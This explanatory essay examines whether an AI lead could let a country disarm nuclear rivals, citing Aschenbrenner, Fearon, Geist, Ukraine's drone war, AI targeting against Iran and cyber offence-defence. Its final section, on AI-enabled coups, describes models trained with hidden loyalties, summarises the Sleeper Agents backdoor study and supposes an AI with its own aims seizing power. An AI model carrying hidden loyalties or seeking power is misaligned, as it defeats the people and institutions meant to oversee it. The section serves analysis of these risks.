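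In Cotra's simple model, a country with five times its rival's computing power and the same number of researchers improves its software √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. If AI systems take over the researchers' work, the country also has five times as much research labour, and its advantage grows to √(5 × 5), or five times. A rival that stole the leader's best model could still run only a fifth as many copies. Controls on chips can therefore protect a lead even when secrecy fails, but some chips get past them. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

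## Could advanced AI defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

A country with most of the world's AI chips might build better weapons than its rivals, but some of those rivals could still destroy its cities. The United States and Russia each have thousands of nuclear warheads, and China has hundreds. If AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, known as a secure second strike, a lead in AI would be worth more than any lead in weapons since 1945.

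### The claim that months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks AI could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give a rival. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons day and night. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.

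At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of progress. But Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months could be decisive, which would require AI to improve much faster. He has in mind a period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months.

He expects this advantage to work even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find submarines and mobile launchers, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and hacking could shut down the networks a government uses to command its forces. Analysts call the destruction of a rival's whole nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike", a term Nikita Lalwani explains in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

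Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, are more cautious. They list five national security problems that AGI might cause: the sudden arrival of "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, non-experts who can build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries race. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the US Senate an example of a wonder weapon, a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply with a cyberattack of its own. A nuclear-armed victim might still be able to launch its missiles. Mitre also told the senators that, judging by military history, adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.

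The Gulf War is a poor precedent for disarming a nuclear power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its army's mistakes made the coalition's technology look better than it was. The coalition also failed at the task most like hunting nuclear missiles, which was destroying Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Its aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets, yet an official American survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

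Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence has a similar weakness. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. At the same success rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would have got through.

### Why a disarming strike is so hard

James Fearon answers these proposals in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He asks what a superintelligence would struggle to do rather than trying to define it, since nobody can describe abilities they cannot yet conceive of. He argues that if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can always imagine a threat that no policy could meet.

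An attacker would have to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores before the rival could use them. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. Suppose the plan has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only 37 per cent of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.99 per cent raises that figure to 90 per cent, but engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be fairly sure that even one step is that reliable.

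Engineers can test many parts of the attack separately, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack against an enemy who is really hiding. The attacker therefore could not know whether its estimate of success was accurate. Fearon thinks AI might improve simulations of the attack, but people would have no way to check whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading.

Defenders can also make some choices at random. Suppose a commander draws lots to decide which of 20 shelters will hold a launcher, and the attacker can bomb only five. The attacker then succeeds a quarter of the time, however intelligent its AI is. AI could still help the attacker by making drones cheap enough to search all 20 shelters, and the defender could respond with more shelters and decoys. Much would then depend on which side could build faster, so Aschenbrenner's robot factories are more important to his case than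 his automated scientists.

An attacker could also target the command network. Governments already keep nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon expects them to isolate these systems more strictly as the threat grows. They can protect the remaining radio links with encryption and random code tables printed on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

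Air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably crossed one on a USB drive. But its makers could spread it slowly and try more than once, and they gained something from every centrifuge they broke. By contrast, an attacker who disabled most of a nuclear force would have started a nuclear war with an enemy that still had the rest.

Missile defence would face decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. A country that lost faith in its missiles could also try to smuggle nuclear bombs in or send them by sea. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if new sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to lakes inside their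 own borders, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

Fearon's countermeasures are convincing if a country has time to use them, but less so if a rival's lead appears suddenly, because a new submarine takes years to build. A worried government could send more submarines to sea and scatter its launchers within days, though forces on high alert are more prone to accidents and false alarms. The attacker would also need time to manufacture and position its sensors and drones, and the other side might notice millions of them.

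Small arsenals are also easier to destroy than large ones. A hundred warheads hidden in separate places are very hard to eliminate, but sinking one submarine destroys every warhead on board. Britain has four missile submarines and normally keeps one on patrol. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding that submarine would have nearly the same chance of disarming Britain, provided it could also hit the boats in port. AI could therefore threaten Britain's deterrent well before it threatened Russia's or America's.

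Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among that country's five biggest problems.

### Too much data and too many decoys

After the Gulf War, some American commanders expected computers to remove most of the uncertainty of battle. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would soon be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. Edward Geist of RAND argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that no computer can be relied on to do this. Herbert Lin explains Geist's two reasons in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

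The data may be wrong, because sensors break down and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about how reliable they are, but any data used to test that theory could also be false.

The other reason is computational. Suppose sensors have picked up 60 objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 37 years to check them all. With 70 objects, it would need about 37,000 years. More sensors can rule out some combinations, but they also produce more data to reconcile.

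Lin points out that this argument applies to the worst case. Software seldom has to check every combination, and a good approximate answer may take far less time. Computer scientists also haven't proved that hard problems of this general kind have no fast solution. The mathematics is therefore a weaker obstacle than it appears. But an approximate answer is less useful for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle, because the attacker can't risk missing even a few launchers.

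Deception is the better reason to doubt that AI will make everything visible. Geist calls systems that produce it "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), reviewing *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, writes that they include faked radio signals and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Geist argues that methods for finding a submarine are also the most powerful tools for hiding one. Lin explains that the defender has an advantage because it knows its own submarines and can test each trick against them, while the attacker has to guess what it will meet. This advantage would shrink if the attacker's AI were years ahead and could recognise tricks that the defender thought were good.

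The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that intelligence alone wins wars. His example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come, but they took a huge risk, because their opponents could have surrounded the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger writes that AI might find the best gamble available, but it would still be a gamble. AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, as today's systems do.

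Speed also has limits. Modern armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, so even the best way through a prepared defence involves heavy losses. An army that relied on AI would constantly lose drones and sensors, and Weisiger expects the replacement rate to limit what it could achieve.

Both writers think AI would matter militarily. Fearon says it could help a country take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In general, he expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

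### Drones in Ukraine

Recent wars have begun to test these arguments with much weaker AI. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region whose Armenian defenders were slower to adopt them. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones on a huge scale and kept adapting. Weisiger describes jammers that cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and simple nets that catch drones before they hit.

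Drone-makers then began connecting some drones to their pilots by a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. Others added software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight after the signal is lost. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's use of AI, reported that such software could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That would have been an enormous advantage if only one side had had it, but both sides copied and countered each other, and neither had made a decisive breakthrough with it by the end of that year.

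In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones deep into Russia in lorries and attacked airfields where Russia kept long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft. Fearon mentions the raid as evidence that a country can smuggle weapons past an enemy's defences. The raid also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because cheap drones destroyed part of a nuclear arsenal, although they did not hit Russia's submarines or land-based missiles.

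### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications to locate enemy positions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI tools had shortened tasks from hours or days to seconds (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). He added that a person always made the final decision to strike.

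CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as would have been possible before the system existed. It is hard to judge how much of the increase came from AI. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said early in the war that it was unclear exactly how American forces were using AI.

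The first day's pace did not last. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. After that, the supply of aircraft, bombs and known targets probably mattered more than the software's speed.

The early attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and the government survived. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. Wishful thinking, an American military culture that expects technology to solve problems, and programme managers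 who exaggerate to win funding may encourage this mistake, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*.

The hunt for Iran's missiles is the nearest thing to a test of Aschenbrenner's first route. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2026), by the pseudonymous military history writer Secretary of Defense Rock, discusses press reports of a secret CIA assessment. According to the assessment, Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles after weeks of bombing. President Trump had said that only 18 or 19 per cent of its missile capability remained. Iran had also reopened nearly all of its underground missile stores and repaired some damaged missiles.

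If the CIA figures are right, the attackers fell far short of a disarming strike. They destroyed perhaps a quarter of the launchers in several weeks, while an attack on a nuclear power would have to destroy practically all of its launchers almost at once. The AI of early 2026 was far from superintelligent, so this does not refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, but it does show that planning strikes ten times as fast helps little against launchers that nobody can find or reach.

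Iran also attacked the equipment that high-tech air power needs. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf countries. If a country relies on AI to combine data from many sensors, its enemies have good reason to attack those sensors.

Faster targeting also endangers civilians. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to RTÉ. Whether AI contributed to the strike is uncertain, but critics have blamed overreliance on AI for some of the war's targeting errors. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts need to know when to question the software's recommendations, which is difficult if they have only seconds.

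### Does better hacking favour attackers?

Mitre's wonder weapon and one of Aschenbrenner's routes both depend on cyberattacks, which have so far done less damage than many people expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their attacks, secrecy rules have hindered them, and they have too few experts for large operations. He expects AI to make cyberattacks much more powerful, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. But predicting the effects may stay difficult, and an attacker would need to predict them almost perfectly to disable a nuclear command network.

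Defenders can use AI experts too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe conclude that in cyberattacks, as in land invasions, growing investment by both sides first favours attackers and later favours defenders.

Software flaws show why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers can use only those that they have found and the defenders have missed. On average that is

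100 × p × (1 − p).

The number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls. But defenders don't repair everything in time. If they repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find, the formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − rp).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 40% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 |
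| 90% | 9 | 58 |
| 99% | 1 | 60 |

In this example, when defenders repair less than half of what they find, more searching helps attackers, however much has already been done. The shift towards defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries.

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploited must have roughly doubled. This suggests that in 2026 more searching had not yet made software safer overall, although defenders probably fixed many flaws before anyone could exploit them.

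The evidence on repairs is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes a VulnCheck review of flaws that Anthropic had found with AI. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The repair rate is about 4 per cent but will rise as maintainers work through the reports, and attackers may not know about most of these flaws. Microsoft, which has far more staff than most software projects, fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* notes that this was more than in any earlier full year.

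Large companies may therefore reach the stage that favours defenders while small projects are still badly exposed. Military networks could be in either position. Some run old software that is slow to update, but outsiders can't easily reach it. A country with much better AI than its rivals could use the delay to find flaws in their systems and repair its own. This would give it a serious advantage in spying and sabotage, but to control a rival's nuclear weapons it would still have to get past air gaps and printed codes.

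### Unknown weapons and the fear of them

Fearon's countermeasures deal with methods that people have already thought of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accuse him of discounting superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Rendall and colleagues compare people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

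They are right that Fearon can't rule out a weapon nobody has imagined, but this doesn't show that such a weapon is likely. Fearon's argument doesn't rest only on a failure to imagine one, because any attacker would still have to deal with random choices and a plan it could not rehearse. If AI invented a method that people could not understand, a president would also have to risk several cities on its advice. That would restrain a cautious leader more than a desperate one, and it would not restrain an AI system acting on its own.

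Rendall and colleagues also argue that fear of a first strike is dangerous even if no such strike could succeed. A government that expects to lose its missiles may be quick to launch them in a crisis. AI makes this worse because it is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Two governments could each believe they were ahead, or one could enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already broken into its networks.

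A weaker power might even let software decide when to launch, so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, for this purpose. Horowitz (2026) concludes tentatively that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their forces would survive an attack.

Fear could also lead to an attack on the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would risk nuclear war over a rival's AI programme that looked harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if one government saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

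If fear is a large part of the problem, governments can reduce it without knowing whether Aschenbrenner or Fearon is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough, whoever gets to AGI first. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter fast-changing AI weapons. Putting missiles on submarines had a similar effect during the Cold War, because a government that knew its missiles would survive could wait before deciding whether a warning of attack was real.

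## Could AI let a few people rule without the many?

Missiles hidden on submarines can deter a foreign attack, but they don't protect citizens from their own leaders. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, run the government and produce food and goods, and those people could refuse. Some researchers think AI could end this dependence, allowing a small group to seize and keep control of a country.

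### How many soldiers does a ruler need?

The Polish-born sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the classic account of this dependence in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that a state uses for war:

participation ratio = people in military service / total population.

Andreski expected rulers to share more wealth and privilege with their soldiers when they need many of them to fight effectively. Unhappy soldiers fight badly, and people with weapons and training can rebel. When a few well-equipped specialists can beat everyone else, they can live off the rest. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought armies shape society "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power".

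The idea is much older. In the fifth century BCE, an anonymous Athenian who disliked democracy still thought it fair that the poor had so much power, because they rowed the warships, which needed about 170 rowers each.

Andreski also considered how easily an armed minority could put down a revolt. He wrote in 1954 that better transport and communications, together with the growing superiority of organised forces over unarmed people, would make it fairly easy to hold down the whole world. He doubted that even the United States would keep its liberal traditions if it ruled everyone.

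### The stirrup and the knight

Medieval knights seem to fit the theory. Horses, armour and training were so expensive that few men could fight as knights, and those who did lived off peasants with few rights. In 1962 Lynn White argued that the stirrup had made these horsemen so effective that, from the 730s, Charles Martel gave them land in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. Historians called this arrangement feudalism.

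In *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, Hemming credits two 1970 articles, by D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach, with demolishing most of White's evidence. Surviving pictures suggest that western Europeans did not use stirrups until at least a century after White's date. Charles's army fought on foot when it beat a Muslim force near Tours in 732. The English knew about stirrups but still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. Even the Norman horsemen in the Bayeux Tapestry, from about 1080, often throw their lances or stab overarm.

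Experiments also weakened White's argument. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns that held the rider in place, and the historian Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. They showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams and two colleagues found that stirrups added less than 30 per cent to the force of a blow, while fifteenth-century saddles and lance rests doubled its energy.

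The historian Stephen Morillo explains the knights differently. Good infantry needs a strong government to train it, so where government is weak, nobles who already own horses do most of the fighting. This is a problem for Andreski as well as White, because it means a low participation ratio can result from inequality instead of causing it.

### Railways and mass armies

The evidence that technology changed the participation ratio is better for the nineteenth century. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers in years when they were at war:

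| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from nearby farms, so an army of millions would soon have starved. France was the first to make major use of railways in war, in 1859. Onorato and colleagues looked for changes after that date, after the French Revolution of 1789, and after 1970, when modern cruise missiles were arriving. They estimated

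share mobilised = country's usual level + 0.003 (from 1789) + 0.021 (from 1859) − 0.020 (from 1970).

The change after 1789 is too small to distinguish from zero, although many historians credit the Revolution with inventing the mass army. From 1859 the share rose by 2.1 percentage points, and forces grew by about two million people. After 1970 the share fell almost all the way back. Railways seem to explain most of the growth in army size from 1859, because the estimated effect of that date nearly disappeared when Onorato and colleagues accounted for the length of each country's railways.

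The evidence for the later fall is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and nuclear weapons had also changed their plans. The railway results depend partly on the two world wars.

### Did soldiers win the vote?

Some of the timing supports Andreski. Between 1868 and 1917, seven of the thirteen powers introduced universal conscription, which the rich could not legally pay to avoid. Britain did so in 1916, and two years later it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that mass war strengthened the case for taxing the rich because poorer people were risking their lives, but governments also badly needed the money.

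Other cases fit poorly. Britain had already extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when its army was made up of volunteers. Russia conscripted serfs for about 150 years before freeing them in 1861. The Soviet Union had 16.3 soldiers per 1,000 people in the 1980s and the United States had 9.1, according to Reason's *Marxists* (1985). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Can You Guess the Countries with the Highest Share of Residents* (2026) estimates that 4 to 5 per cent of North Koreans are serving, more than the great powers' wartime average in the twentieth century.

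Rulers can reward soldiers without giving them political rights. Stack's *The Political Economy of Income Inequality* (1980) repeats Andreski's example of Nazi Germany, which took away political rights but provided cheap housing and steady work. Leaders can also try to make people more willing to fight. The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites with conscript armies took less for themselves, provided more public services and promoted a common national identity.

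Groups also differ in what they gain from serving. The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy calls the ability to turn military service into rewards such as civil rights "convertibility", and treats the participation ratio as only one of five influences on it. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the southern states could not vote until the 1960s.

Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other great powers. That could mean military service helps people win the right to vote, or that people who can vote are more willing to fight. Mass service probably strengthened some people's claims to political rights, especially where unions and parties were already pressing them, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining those rights.

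### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

Voting rights survived the end of the mass army. When the United States stopped conscription in 1973, no one lost the vote. One reason may be that rulers still needed people in other jobs. In March 1920 a German politician, Wolfgang Kapp, seized Berlin with mutinous troops. Civil servants refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers acted slowly, and lawmakers got in and voted against martial law within three hours.

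In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove these checks by doing the work of soldiers, officials and other workers. It would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot then has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people need to know, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

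Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. In one, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. A president might commission military robots that follow every command from the top, and defend this by arguing that soldiers are supposed to obey too. But human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order to the press. This route is the simplest, but carrying it out fully would require robots that can do soldiers' work. AI could replace many officials and analysts sooner.

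The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could also train a system to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve its customers. If armed forces then used the system widely, the people it secretly served could turn it against the government. A system that helped to build later ones could pass this hidden loyalty on to them.

Researchers have shown that part of this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. But a simple trigger is much easier to build than a loyalty that survives years of testing and guides sensible decisions in a crisis.

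The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If AI speeds up its own development, a few people in one company or government might control systems far better than anyone else's. They could set thousands of copies to work on hacking, propaganda, weapons design and political strategy. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have only weaker AI to help them look. But to keep power, a group that took it this way would still need loyal people or machines to police the country.

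A leader who relied on machines would also have to trust them. If the AI had aims of its own, it would be well placed to take power for itself, with few people left who could stop it.

### Drones in place of infantry

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion about soldiers by looking at costs. In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, he quotes his 2013 forecast that autonomous drones would replace the infantryman. Guns had made ordinary people valuable in war because a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life. Drones could reverse this once they cost less than soldiers. Smith thinks the fighting in Ukraine has proved him right, although people still pilot most of the drones there.

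Smith is mainly concerned with how countries must change to win wars, while Davidson and his co-authors worry about who controls the machines at home. Smith also ties political power too closely to weapons. Guns spread through European armies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but kings kept most of their subjects out of politics long afterwards.

The change in costs matters even without a coup. Peltier (2025), in *The Relationship between Military Spending & Inequality*, reviews research on many countries and concludes that higher military spending usually widens inequality. Spending is more likely to narrow inequality when much of it pays for low-skilled labour, and to widen it when the money goes to equipment and highly paid specialists. The evidence is mixed, but armed forces that buy drones instead of hiring soldiers would shift spending toward the kind more likely to widen inequality.

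### What could stop a small group?

Cheap drones and open-weight AI models also arm the weak. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and rebels could use it to kill a dictator or disable a power station. But drones also make the size of a population less important. Under Lanchester's square law, 100,000 soldiers facing ten million armed citizens would each have to be 10,000 times as effective as an opponent to force a draw. If drones do the fighting, the number of drones matters more than the number of people. A government with ten times as many drones as the rebels would lose only if each rebel drone were more than 100 times as effective as one of its own. Open models have a similar limit, since a government with most of the computing power can run far more copies. Cheap weapons would therefore put a dictator in more danger but might not end his rule.

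The need for workers is a stronger check for now. Smith himself expects long drone wars to depend on which side can manufacture more, and manufacturing requires mines, chip factories and power stations. Workers there could strike, as German workers did in 1920. But a coup might succeed within days with weapons already in store, and a government could gradually replace strikers as robots improved.

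Institutions could also require AI systems to obey the law. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to build systems that refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best models. If the rules worked, AI could be a better safeguard than soldiers, because every copy would refuse an illegal order and none would give in to threats. But one person who secretly changed the model could make every copy obey. Some orders are also hard to judge, since leaders who seize extra powers often have an emergency decree or a friendly court on their side.

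The history of armies suggests that people can bargain for more when rulers need them, but not that rulers take rights back as soon as they need fewer soldiers. It therefore gives only limited support to a forecast about AI, which might have a different effect because it could also replace officials and workers.

Oil states are a closer comparison, because oil brings in a lot of money with few workers. Saudi Arabia's rulers have long relied on oil money, and they fund generous public services but hold no national elections. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed democratic, but it already had free elections and independent courts. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself harms democracy. Even the Saudi government still depends on soldiers, police and millions of foreign workers, so nobody has yet seen how rulers behave when they need very few people.
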